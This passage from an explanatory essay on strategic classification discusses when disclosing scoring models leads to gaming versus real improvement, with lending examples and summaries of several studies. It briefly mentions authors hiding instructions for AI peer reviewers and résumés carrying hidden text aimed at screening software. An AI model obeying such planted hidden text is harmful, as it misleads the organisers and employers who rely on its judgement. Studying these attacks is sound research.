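The good borrower with a score of 610 who opens a card to reach the cutoff of 640 meets all the conditions, if the lender offers no appeal and can lend to everyone who qualifies. A bad borrower at 590 who does the same fails the first condition. The authors who hid instructions may have had a real grievance about careless reviews, but they could have complained to the organisers. They also concealed what they were doing and, where places were limited, competed unfairly with other authors.

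The second condition also gives the decision-maker a responsibility. A lender that gives people clear reasons for its decisions and a working way to appeal has a much stronger complaint against those who game its score than a lender that gives them neither.

People who value autonomy for its own sake would still drop the first condition, because they think a person may resist being judged even by a fair rule. The applicant whose rivals have all paid for coaching is also a hard case, because nobody can tell whether her own coaching restores the ranking or distorts it further.

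## Does letting people see or query the model lead to gaming?

Organisations that score people often refuse to explain how, arguing that people who knew the rules would game them. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) gives several examples from American policing. The Baltimore County police would not disclose even the legal requirements for using their phone-tracking equipment, in case that showed how they used it. New York's police objected to handing over data on stop-and-frisk searches because it would reveal their methods. If secrecy does prevent gaming, a lender has a good reason to tell the woman with the $3,000 card debt as little as the law allows, but if it doesn't, she is denied useful information without any benefit.

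### Three conditions for gaming

Cofone and Strandburg think that blanket claims of this kind are overblown. They argue that disclosing a model can lead to gaming only under three conditions:

1. The model uses inputs that have only a loose connection to what the decision-maker cares about.
2. People can change those inputs.
3. People can understand how the model combines its inputs, and can change several of them together in the right way.

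Even then, people will game the model only if a better decision is worth more to them than the changes cost.

The loan example meets all three conditions. A high card limit is a loose sign of reliability, almost anyone can apply for another card, and the model uses a simple ratio of debt to limit. Many other systems don't meet all three. An employer that prefers tall people for restocking shelves can disclose this without encouraging gaming, because a candidate who is 5'1" can't make herself taller. Knowing about the preference would, however, let her point out that short people are better at stocking the low shelves.

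When an input is closely connected to the target, changing it tends to be difficult or risky. Police might treat a plane ticket bought with cash at the last minute as a sign of drug smuggling. A smuggler who learns this could book two weeks ahead with a credit card, but he would leave a trail, and he may not know his plans that early.

Some information also helps people challenge a system without helping them game it. In one of Cofone and Strandburg's examples, a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime, but its model predicts whether the police will arrest him again for any offence. Prisoners can't use that fact to raise their scores, but they and the public can object that arrests are a poor measure of violence. The board could also disclose where its data come from, and list the model's inputs without their weights. Distinguishing such information from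 the kind that enables gaming would help a court weigh a company's trade secrets against a person's right to an explanation.

The third condition is weaker than it looks when people can query the model. Someone with a score simulator doesn't need to understand the formula, because she can try one change after another and keep whatever works. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report about a man who did this to a digital lender without being told its rule. He used 30 SIM cards to generate data, spent several months studying which applications got loans, and then took $30,000 in a single day.

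People can also game a model when they know its inputs but not the weights. Most borrowers can guess that a lender favors savings and counts debt against them. Cofone and Strandburg say that people can't game the inputs Canadian banks disclose for mortgages, such as income, employment and liquid assets. That seems too strong for liquid assets, since an applicant could borrow money for a week to raise their balance.

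Decision-makers may also exaggerate the threat. A lender that fears gaming can hide its model or pay for information that is harder to game, and hiding the model is usually cheaper. Secrecy can also cover up bias or careless design. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want decision-makers to explain what people could do with each piece of information, instead of simply asserting that people will game the system.

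### What secrecy costs when people guess

People who can't see a rule still respond to what they think it is, and the lender then has to cope with their mistakes. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* measures the result as the *price of opacity*, which is the lender's error rate when its rule is secret minus its error rate when the same rule is public:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

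Here f is the lender's rule and f̂ is people's estimate of it. The term err(f, f̂) is the share of wrong decisions when the lender applies f but people respond to f̂.

In the earlier example, 200 applicants have scores from 500 to 699, and each can add up to 40 points. Those who start at 600 or above are good borrowers, so a lender with a public bar of 640 makes no mistakes. Suppose the lender hides the bar, and everyone's guess is wrong by five points.

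| Where applicants think the bar is | What good borrowers below 640 do | Wrong decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 640 (correct) | All move to 640 and get loans | 0 |
| 645 | Those from 600 to 604 give up, and the rest move to 645 and get loans | 5 |
| 635 | Those below 635 move to 635, the others do nothing, and none gets a loan | 40 |

The price of opacity is 2.5% if people guess too high and 20% if they guess too low. Only five applicants have a starting score between 635 and 640, so the guess would look very accurate if compared with the real rule on the original scores. The damage is much greater than that comparison suggests because everyone who raises their score to meet the cutoff stops exactly where they think it is. An applicant could protect herself by aiming well past her guess, but getting the loan would then take more effort.

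The paper proves that, for a given rule, secrecy can only turn loan approvals into refusals. Some of the applicants refused because of secrecy are bad risks, and refusing them corrects a mistake, so the price of opacity can be negative. But it must be positive if secrecy changes enough results. Suppose the public rule gets 5% of decisions wrong. Then at most 5% of applicants can be bad risks whom secrecy keeps out. If secrecy changes the result for more than 10% of applicants, more than 5% must be good borrowers who lose their loans, so the lender makes more mistakes than under the public rule.

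The paper also tested the idea on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a site where people lend to each other. It simulated applicants' responses rather than observing real ones. Each simulated applicant estimated the rule from a sample of other people's applications and results. With small samples, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, far more than any real borrower is likely to see, secrecy still added about 4 points.

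Most of this harm fell on people with little information. When people had only small samples to learn from, the lender refused about half of the good borrowers it would have accepted under a public rule. Prosper also recorded which users knew each other, which shows what particular people might have learned from their contacts. One user would have got a loan with her existing record, but the lender had refused all but one of the contacts she learned from. She formed the wrong idea of the rule, changed her record to fit it and was refused.

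These results apply to a lender that has raised its bar because it expects people to game a public rule. A lender that keeps the rule secret and leaves its bar where it was may do well, provided that secrecy stops people from responding. In the Prosper test, the lender that had prepared for gaming did as badly with poorly informed applicants as it would have if nobody had responded. Much of the price of opacity may therefore come from preparing for gaming that doesn't happen.

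Secrecy can also slow down a lender that is still learning which rule to use. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who arrive one at a time. After each decision, the decision-maker finds out what the applicant deserved and can change the rule. Applicants can't see the current rule but know the earlier ones, much as university applicants know the cut-offs from past years. They respond to an average of the earlier rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. When γ is close to 0, they respond almost only to the latest of these rules, and when it is close to 1, older rules count nearly as much as recent ones.

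Shao and colleagues prove that secrecy can multiply the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. This happens because applicants with long memories keep responding to rules that the lender has already dropped. In other cases, secrecy can multiply mistakes by k, the largest number of different starting records that people could change into the same record. A person with no chance of acceptance leaves her record alone if the rule is public, so the lender sees her original record, but she may change it in vain if the rule is secret. The lender then can't tell which of the k records she started with.

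Both factors describe the worst case, in which applicants arrive in the order that causes the most mistakes. The proof also assumes that some fixed rule would have decided every case correctly, which is rarely true in lending. Secrecy would usually cause far fewer extra mistakes than this, but the proof gives no estimate of how many.

### Publishing several possible rules

A lender could also disclose part of its rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study a decision-maker that publishes a set of possible rules and uses one of them. In their example, a firm announces that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not both. Candidates who are good at only one have to prepare for the other, while those who are good at both need no extra preparation.

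The method relies on people being cautious. They change their inputs only if the change would get them accepted under every rule in the set and the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. Each rule the lender adds therefore leaves fewer people with a change worth making. Whether the lender gains or loses depends on whether the people who give up are mostly bad risks or mostly good ones.

In a simulation by Hikri and Rosenfeld, a rule that ignored gaming got 62.9% of decisions right once people had responded to it, while a single public rule that anticipated gaming got 88.4% right. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with two published rules and 99.2% with three. But the simulation suited the method well. Hikri and Rosenfeld used three straight lines to decide which simulated people were good risks, and no single line could separate the good risks from the bad. The method found one of the three lines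 to use for its decisions, then published versions of the other two, which only influenced who tried to get accepted.

Real data would rarely fit so neatly. In another simulation, accuracy rose with the number of published rules, while the average cost to good applicants fell, then rose moderately. Hikri and Rosenfeld conclude that neither full secrecy nor full disclosure is best, and suggest that a regulator could limit how vague a decision-maker may be.

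Hiding only the cut-off achieves less. Suppose the lender uses a cut-off of 600 but announces only that it is somewhere from 600 to 640. Cautious applicants all aim for 640, so the lender makes the same decisions as with a public cut-off of 640, and good borrowers face the same burden. If some applicants gamble that the cut-off is low, the bad borrowers among them will get in.

The method also treats every response as gaming. Someone who would have paid off her debts to meet a known rule may give up if she also has to build up her savings. The lender would then lose a customer who was about to become reliable.

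### A field experiment with phone users in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues measured how much real people in Kenya game a rule when they can see it, which none of these models shows. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they built an app that 1,557 people installed. It recorded more than 1,000 facts about how each person used their phone, such as when they made calls and which apps they opened. The app imitated the lending apps many Kenyans use, which base loan amounts on phone records. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants small rewards instead.

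The experiment had three parts:

1. In some weeks, participants got a fixed payment whatever they did. This showed how they normally used their phones.
2. In other weeks, the app paid them for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call they received, up to a limit. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, and sometimes deducted money instead.
3. In the final part, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income, were intelligent or had some other characteristic.

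The random payments in the second part showed how hard each behaviour was to change, which is the cost in the best-response formula. Paying a typical person 1 cent per text sent would lead to an estimated 30 or so more texts a week. Paying 1 cent per call would lead to about two more calls if the payment was for calls made, and about one more if it was for calls received. Complicated patterns, such as how much someone's texting varied from day to day, were much harder to change than simple counts. This gives some support to Cofone and Strandburg's third condition.

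People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who said they had advanced technical skills found it about 9% easier, and people at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as people at the 10th. Such differences in gaming ability make a score less informative.

The researchers then built standard rules and manipulation-robust rules, which anticipated people's responses. For income, the standard rule rewarded calls and deducted about 0.4 shillings per text sent. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction to about 0.1 shillings per text, because people can easily send fewer texts.

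They also decided at random who would see the rule. In the opaque version, participants learned only what the app was trying to guess and how much they could earn. In the transparent version, they also got the formula in plain words. In one example from the paper's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the payment starts at 200 shillings, falls by 1 shilling for every 10 texts sent and another for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, and rises by 5 shillings for every 10 calls made. These participants also got a screen with sliders, where they could enter any number of texts and calls and see what they would earn. This gave them more generous query access than any credit score simulator, since the sliders used the actual rule.

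The October 2025 version of the paper gives these results, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess. Each figure is a root mean squared error, the typical gap in dollars between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them.

| Situation | Standard rule | Manipulation-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal phone use, no reward for changing it | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Secret rule | 3.78 | 3.71 |
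| Public rule, as the model predicted | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Public rule, as it turned out | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The paper reports a 9.3% rise for the robust rule, but this compares the robust rule's error when public with the standard rule's error when secret. Compared with its own error when secret, the rise is about 11%. The July 2023 version of an earlier draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018), reported 17% and 6%, so the exact sizes depend on details of the analysis. In both versions, disclosure made predictions worse, and anticipating gaming removed more than half of the added error.

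Participants' behaviour also supports this. When they could see the rule, about 75% of the estimated changes went in the direction it rewarded, compared with about 39% when they couldn't. Participants who had to guess how a high earner uses a phone seem to have guessed wrong. On average they made fewer calls and sent more texts, but the secret rule rewarded the opposite. Most of the individual estimates are too imprecise to be reliable on their own.

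Secrecy therefore worked in this experiment, but the conditions favoured it. The design ensured that nobody who had seen the formula for a characteristic later faced a secret rule for the same characteristic. A real lender can't ensure this, because its rule may stay in use for years, during which borrowers can compare notes and some may use many SIM cards to test it.

People also gamed the public rule much less than the model predicted, even though they had the formula and a calculator. The model predicted that the standard rule's error would more than double to $7.78, but it rose only to $4.64. This fits the doubts about models that assume everyone responds perfectly.

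The rules were also weak to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in participants' incomes, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. Phone use was therefore a very loose proxy, so the first of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions clearly held. A lender that relies on debts and past repayments might lose less by disclosing its rule.

The experiment's most important limit is that it could not show improvement. Each characteristic was fixed, so making more calls for a week could not raise anyone's income, and any response to the rule could only be gaming. In lending, some people who learn the rule will pay off their debts, a benefit the experiment could not capture. The 23% is therefore an estimate of the loss from disclosure when nobody can improve.

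Few lenders could run such an experiment before launching a product. The online appendix examines a cheaper method, asking people how much they would change their behaviour for a given reward. Their answers implied that making calls was only about 1.4 times as hard to change as sending texts, compared with about 14 times in the experiment. Even rough answers may be useful, though. For a public rule about income, the model predicted an error of $3.88 with the standard method, $3.64 with a robust rule based on the survey and $3.59 with one based on the experiment. For intelligence, the three predicted errors were almost the same.

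### Applicants who cannot query the system

Job applicants usually can't test how screening software would treat their résumés, but some try to game it anyway. In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Zhang and colleagues studied 196,682 résumés and found that about 1% contained hidden text meant for screening software. More than 90% of this text claimed qualifications. Unlike the researchers who hid instructions for AI reviewers, few of these applicants tried to give the software instructions.

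They did not need access to the model to think of this. Cofone and Strandburg point out that some inputs are so obviously relevant that people will expect a decision-maker to use them, and qualifications are the clearest example in hiring. An employer can't keep it secret that its software looks for them. Secrecy about the details may still discourage tricks, because an applicant who doesn't know whether one will work has less reason to risk it.

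The study had no comparison group of applicants who could test hidden text, so it can't show how many would have used it if testing had been possible. Some applicants may have avoided it out of honesty or fear of getting caught. The 1% also leaves out people who exaggerated openly.

### Two disclosures with opposite results

Two cases from outside AI show how differently people can respond when they learn more about a score. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the Colombian poverty score mentioned earlier, which relied on facts that interviewers collected about each household. Around the time local officials received the formula, many more households began to score just on the eligible side of the cut-off than just on the other side. The gap was larger in places where elections for mayor were more competitive, which suggests that politicians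 were using the benefits to win votes.

Defenders of secrecy can fairly cite this case, but the officials who learned the formula could also influence its inputs. Cofone and Strandburg regard false inputs as a minor risk when a third party supplies the data, because applicants rarely have access to its records. In Colombia, the people in charge of the records had their own reasons to change them. Hiding the formula from households would not have helped much if officials still had it.

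Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran an experiment with more than 400,000 people in the United States who had student loans. They sent messages to a randomly chosen group about the chance to see their credit scores. This group made fewer late payments than the others and their scores rose, although the average effects were small. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their scores.

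The fall in late payments is a real improvement. The messages may have worked by correcting people's overoptimism about their own records. Some borrowers may also have opened cards to raise their scores, but opening cards can't have caused the fall in late payments.

The two cases differ in more than whether people saw a score or a formula, so they don't establish that disclosing a formula is riskier. Lenders recorded the borrowers' payments, so borrowers could not simply write down a better answer, and paying on time was an obvious way to raise their scores. In Colombia, changing an answer was far easier than changing how poor a household was, and the formula did not reward improvement, because a household that became richer would have lost its benefits.

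### How people misread a rule they can see

People may also misunderstand a rule that a decision-maker has published in full. In focus groups for the Kenyan experiment, Björkegren and colleagues found that people had trouble with decimals and complicated sums, so the researchers rounded the weights and wrote "3 Ksh per 10 text messages" instead of 0.3 shillings per message. They also limited each rule to three inputs so that people could read it on a small screen. A real credit model may have dozens of inputs, and few lenders would simplify it this much just to make it easier to explain.

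Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, model people who misjudge how much weight a rule gives each input, and so put too much effort into some inputs and too little into others. The paper's user studies support the idea that people respond to algorithms with such biases.

Suppose a score gives 6 points for each unit of debt that a borrower pays off and 1 point for each new card, and both changes have a cost parameter of 1. A borrower who knows these weights pays off 6 units and opens one card, which raises her score by 37 points. A borrower who thinks the weights are 5 and 2 pays off 5 units and opens two cards, which raises her score by 32 points. The second borrower loses little overall, because she also spends less effort. But a lender that subtracts an expected gain of 37 points from everyone's score will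 score her 5 points too low.

She has also improved less and gamed more than the lender expected. If she had thought the weights were 7 and 0, she would have paid off 7 units of debt and opened no cards, and the lender would have been better off than if she had understood the rule. So misreading the rule can help or harm the lender, depending on whether people overrate the inputs that make them better borrowers or those that only raise their scores.

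## Can a model be built to reward improvement?

A borrower who overestimates how much a score rewards paying off debt will pay off more of it. A lender could get the same result on purpose by giving debt more weight. How much this helps depends on how hard each input is to change and whether changing it makes people better borrowers, and the added weight often makes the score less accurate.

### A score with two inputs

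Suppose a score has two inputs, the debt a person has paid down and the extra accounts she has opened. Each unit of debt paid down raises the target by 0.6. Extra accounts don't raise it, but they are much easier to get, so their cost parameter is 0.5, compared with 3 for debt. With quadratic costs, as before, people change each input by its weight divided by its cost parameter.

Suppose a model fitted to past records gives debt a weight of 0.6 and accounts, a proxy for reliability, a weight of 0.4. People then pay down 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2 units of debt and open 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 units of accounts. Their scores rise by 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, but the target rises by only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so about 27% of the gain in score reflects real improvement.

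| Weight on debt | Weight on accounts | Rise in score | Rise in target | Share of the gain that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 27% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 100% |

Cutting the weight on accounts to 0.1 makes most of the gain real, but only because people waste less effort on accounts. They pay down no more debt than before. To get them to pay down more, the lender has to raise the weight on debt above its true effect, and the score then overstates their improvement. As with gaming, the lender can correct for this only if everyone responds in the same way.

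Dropping accounts from the model would make the whole gain real, but at the possible cost in accuracy mentioned earlier.

These figures depend on quadratic costs, under which people change both inputs at least a little. If each unit of change cost the same, people would put all their effort into the input with the most weight per unit of cost. They would only open accounts if the weights were 0.6 on debt and 0.4 on accounts, and only pay down debt if the weights were 0.9 and 0.1.

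### When the lender sees only the result

In this example, each action changes a different input, but often several actions change the same one. The woman with the $3,000 debt can lower the share of her credit limit that she owes either by paying off debt or by opening cards. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when an evaluator that can't tell such actions apart can still encourage the kind of effort it wants.

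Their example is a student with limited time who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. The teacher sees only the test and homework marks. In a simple version, an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. If the teacher weights the marks equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counted for 80%, an hour of cheating would add 2.4 points, so the student would cheat. Studying adds the most when the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

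If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, no weights on the marks would get the student to study. The student could replace that hour with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 20 minutes left over. In general, an evaluator can get people to put all their effort into one action only if no mix of other actions produces features at least as good for less effort.

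If the condition holds, a weighted sum of the features is enough to get the student to take the action. Otherwise, no rule can do so, however complicated, unless it sometimes lowers a student's score when a feature improves. The right weights depend on how much time the student has, but whether the condition holds does not.

A lender could use this result by adding the total amount owed to its model. Paying off $2,000 would improve both inputs, while opening new cards would improve only the share of the woman's credit limit in use. With enough weight on the total, paying off debt becomes the better choice. But if her brother would lend her $2,000 until the bank decided, she could improve both inputs with little effort. No weights on these two inputs would then make her pay off the debt from her own earnings.

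Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how every kind of effort affects the features, and that people respond perfectly. They also leave out prediction, since everyone starts from the same point and the evaluator wants to encourage an action, not find out who will repay. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to accept-or-reject decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule or how one feature affects another.

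### Why accuracy and improvement can conflict

In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) consider three goals a decision-maker may have: predicting outcomes accurately after people have responded, making those outcomes as good as possible, and finding weights that match the true effects of the features. They say that a rule weighting each feature by its true effect can meet all three goals when the decision-maker sees every feature that affects the outcome.

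The two-input score fits this. With weights of 0.6 and 0, the score rises exactly as much as the target, and no other weights of the same overall size would bring more improvement. (Some such limit is necessary, since a lender could always get more improvement by making every weight larger.)

By the paper's own formula, though, the goals of accurate prediction and improvement fully agree only if people can change every feature that matters equally easily. If the second input were on-time payments, with a true effect of 0.6 and a cost parameter of 0.5, weights of 0.6 on both inputs would predict correctly and raise the target by 0.84. Moving most of the weight to payments, which are easier to change, would raise the target by about 1.03 with weights of the same overall size, but the score would no longer predict correctly.

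The goals conflict much more when some features are hidden. In the paper's example, a car insurer can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan and have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving reduce accident costs, each by 1 per unit. Buying a new car makes people drive 2 units more defensively, because they want to protect it. Learning to ride a motorcycle gets them the licence but makes them drive 2 units less defensively.

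- If the insurer rewards the licence, its rule correctly reflects a cause of safety. But a customer who gets a licence for the discount gains 1 and loses 2, so she ends up more likely to crash.
- If it rewards car ownership, customers who buy cars become safer by 2. But it gives the same discount to people who already owned a car and are no safer than before.
- If it rewards minivans, it predicts well until customers respond, but, as in the earlier minivan example, buying one makes nobody safer.

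The rule that makes driving safest would reward car ownership and penalise the licence, even though the licence by itself makes people safer.

Shavit and colleagues also show how a decision-maker could find the rule that improves outcomes most without knowing the causes in advance. A lender with the two-input score could do it with three groups of applicants:

1. Give both inputs a weight of 0 and record how well people repay.
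2. Give debt a weight of 1 and accounts 0. People pay down a third of a unit, and the target rises by 0.2.
3. Give accounts a weight of 1 and debt 0. People open 2 units of accounts, and the target doesn't change.

The best weights are proportional to these gains, so all the weight goes to debt. The lender doesn't need to know how hard the changes are for people to make or how many features it can't see. Miller and colleagues proved that designing such rules takes causal knowledge, and the lender gets that knowledge by running an experiment.

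To run the experiment, the lender has to make real loans under rules it knows are poor. It also has to wait for the outcomes each time, so the method suits short-term loans better than something like predicting someone's career. The method assumes that new people arrive in every round, because someone who opened accounts under one rule would still have them under the next.

Finding the most accurate rule is harder. The paper gives an efficient method that works when a model fitted without accounting for people's responses overestimates how much those responses improve outcomes, because the lender can reduce the weights that are too high. If the model underestimates the effect, the lender must raise the weights without knowing by how much.

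### Trading accuracy for improvement

Chen and colleagues put the trade-off into the training of the model. Their method chooses the linear model h that minimises

P(h(x_M) ≠ y) + λ × P(h(x_I) ≠ +1)

Here x_M is a person's inputs after she has made the best changes she can to manipulable features alone, x_I is the same for improvable features, and y is the recorded outcome. The first term is the share of wrong decisions if everyone games, and the second is the share of people the model would still refuse after they had done their best to improve. The number λ sets how much the second term matters. If it is close to 0, the model only resists gaming, and if it is very large, the model accepts everyone.

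They compared this with three other methods on public datasets. They calculated how people would respond, and assumed that manipulation was easier than improvement. The table gives the results for a credit card default dataset and a census dataset used to predict income. "Error" is the error rate after everyone has gamed the model. "Improvement" is the share of people with a bad recorded outcome whom the model would accept if they changed only improvable features.

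| Method | Credit: error | Credit: improvement | Income: error | Income: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 34.7% | 43.7% | 49.2% | 26.0% |
| Leaves out manipulable features | 29.7% | 40.8% | 33.6% | 61.7% |
| Resists all adaptation | 36.9% | 34.6% | 28.6% | 31.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 29.4% | 55.5% | 29.0% | 52.1% |

The method did well on both measures, but on the income dataset, leaving out manipulable features brought more improvement, contrary to the paper's claim that the method brought the most on every dataset. As λ rose from 0.01 to 10, improvement and error tended to rise together on all four real datasets.

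The improvement figures show whether honest changes would be enough, not whether people would choose them. Chen and colleagues prove that if a model gives any weight to a manipulable feature, nearly everyone who responds will change that feature. They also assume that the improvable features are already known. When they deliberately labelled a manipulable feature as improvable in a made-up dataset with known causes, their method's error after gaming rose from 20.6% to 25.3%, and leaving out the features still labelled manipulable did better on both measures.

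### A stricter bar can encourage improvement

Changing the threshold can also affect what people do. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) assumes that improvement is harder than gaming but tends to raise the score more.

Suppose gaming costs 10 and can raise a score by up to 40 points, while improvement costs 20, can raise it by up to 80 points, and makes anyone a reliable borrower. A loan is worth 40, and people who start with a score of 600 or more are already reliable.

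| Starting score | Bar at 600 | Bar at 640 |
|---|---|---|
| 520 to 559 | Improves and repays | Does nothing |
| 560 to 599 | Games and probably defaults | Improves and repays |
| 600 to 639 | Gets the loan for free | Games and repays |
| 640 or more | Gets the loan for free | Gets the loan for free |

People game the system instead of improving if gaming is easier and raises their scores enough. Gaming can't get unreliable borrowers over the higher bar, so only reliable ones still do it. If scores are evenly spread, the same number of people improve under either bar. If more people start just below 600 than further down, more people improve under the higher bar.

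In the full model, the gains from each action are partly random. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates people's responses sets a stricter threshold to protect its profits, and that this also steers unqualified people towards improvement. The result depends on improvement being able to raise a score by more than gaming can. If opening accounts could also add 80 points, everyone in the table who needed extra points would game. Reliable borrowers who start below the stricter threshold also bear the social burden described earlier.

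A firm that sets its thresholds to equalise acceptance rates between groups, without considering how people will respond, can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. In the example, lowering that group's threshold from 640 to 600 would let people who start between 560 and 599 go back to gaming. The paper's simulations, based on statistics about FICO scores, suggest that a firm that anticipates these responses can meet the same fairness requirement and preserve the incentive.

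Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, study a direct requirement that groups have similar incentives to make changes that an outside body considers desirable. In their tests on census data, the requirement reduced accuracy most when the groups already differed in the features that the outside body wanted people to improve.

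### Learning a rule when people really improve

If every change were real, a lender could set its threshold slightly wrong and still make no wrong decisions. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Suppose again that there are 200 applicants with scores from 500 to 699, and that everyone can add up to 40 points. The right decision depends on whether an applicant was qualified before the change if they gamed the score, but on whether they are qualified after it if they improved.

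| Bar | Wrong decisions if the points are gaming | Wrong decisions if the points are improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 590 | 50 | 50 |
| 600 | 40 | 0 |
| 620 | 20 | 0 |
| 640 | 0 | 0 |
| 650 | 10 | 10 |

When applicants really improve, any bar from 600 to 640 makes no mistakes, because everyone who reaches it has become reliable and every reliable applicant can reach it. The lender can learn such a bar from a limited number of past cases, whereas normally it could only get close to zero error. But a bar 10 points too low leads to 50 mistakes, because people improve just enough to reach it without becoming reliable, while a bar 10 points too high leads to only 10, so cautious models do better. In tests on three real datasets and one synthetic one, models that penalised wrong acceptances more heavily often started with higher error rates, but these fell quickly as the simulated people became able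 to improve more.

The paper also shows that improvement can make learning much easier or much harder. Normally, an algorithm can learn a family of rules from examples only if the family has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how complex its rules can be. When people can improve, a finite VC dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning.

If anyone can become like anyone else, the lender needs to find just one reliable borrower and accept only people who match her, since everyone will copy her and become reliable. With 93 past cases, the lender can be 99% sure of an error rate of 5% or less, however complicated the true pattern is.

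Now suppose that a single unknown score within the good range marks bad borrowers. Normally this hardly matters, because almost nobody has that score. But if the lender's rule accepts it, everyone who can move might move there. In the paper's example, some people can move anywhere and others can't move at all, and no algorithm can guarantee an average error below 25%. The proof assumes the worst case, in which people who could move to several points the rule accepts choose a bad one.

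Attias and colleagues find that learning with improvement can be harder than learning when everyone games. They also identify a broad class of rules that always remains learnable, including single thresholds and rules that accept anyone whose inputs all fall within set ranges. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) continues this work and also covers algorithms that may choose a rule outside the family they are trying to learn.

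These results assume that every change is real. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) instead assume that someone who changes her inputs becomes as likely to repay as people who already had those inputs. For a single score, the best threshold then lies between the one for a population that never responds and the one for a population that only games, which is from 600 to 640 in the running example. They also prove that the number of past cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

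A lender can use their method without waiting to see how people respond, because it estimates the chance of repayment from past records. But it assumes that a feature predicts repayment just as well after people have changed it, which is false for proxies. In the two-input example, accounts had a weight of 0.4 based on past records, so this method would count the whole rise of 0.44 as improvement when only 0.12 is real. Shrivastava and colleagues say that their assumptions suit features such as skills and substantive credentials better than mere signals. To use the method safely, a lender would still need to know which of its features are mere signals.

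### Promotion and relegation

The examples so far involve a single decision, where nobody has a reason to improve if gaming is easier and raises the score just as much. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, study people who face a series of tests. Passing moves them up a level, failing moves them down, and an inconclusive result leaves them where they are. Higher levels bring greater rewards.

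Suppose a share γ of any improvement remains at the next test, while gaming has to be repeated for every test. A unit of improvement takes effort c⁺, a unit of gaming takes effort c⁻, and people value a reward at the next test β times as much as one now. Improving by one unit now saves later effort worth βγc⁺ today, so the net effort is (1 − βγ)c⁺. If that is greater than c⁻, nobody will improve, whatever the thresholds.

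Suppose improvement costs 3 per unit and gaming costs 0.5. If β and γ are both 0.9, the real cost of improvement is (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) × 3 = 0.57. That is more than the cost of gaming, so people will only game. If β and γ are both 0.95, the real cost of improvement falls to about 0.29, and the right thresholds can get people to improve.

With just one test, both low and high thresholds can lead to gaming. In the model, reaching a higher level also builds skill, as when a good exam result gets a student more attention from the teacher. If the threshold is low, people can rely on this boost and game part or all of the way to it. If it is somewhat higher, everyone who tries to pass makes an honest effort. If it is higher still, people close to it improve and those further away try to game it, and if it is at the top of the scale, nobody improves. Huang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions,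 a suitable series of thresholds can lead people to any level through honest effort alone.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) compares people who never game with people who never improve, using tests whose random results depend on people's scores. If the thresholds rise in small steps, people who never game can do better in the long run. Under other rules, people who game do better, and completely unqualified people reach very high levels.

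Repeated tests suit exams and professional certificates better than lending. A student who cheats has to cheat again on the next test, but a borrower who opens a credit card to raise their credit score can keep it for years. Paying off debt may also be less lasting than learning, since people can run up the balance again. If the effects of gaming last longer than those of improvement, repeated tests favor gaming.

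### What researchers have tested

None of these papers tested its design on real applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan, and Shavit and colleagues, prove their results mathematically. The later papers add simulations, in which the researchers decide how people respond and which changes count as improvement. The Kenyan experiment involved real people, but it tested rules that resist gaming, and its participants had no way to improve.

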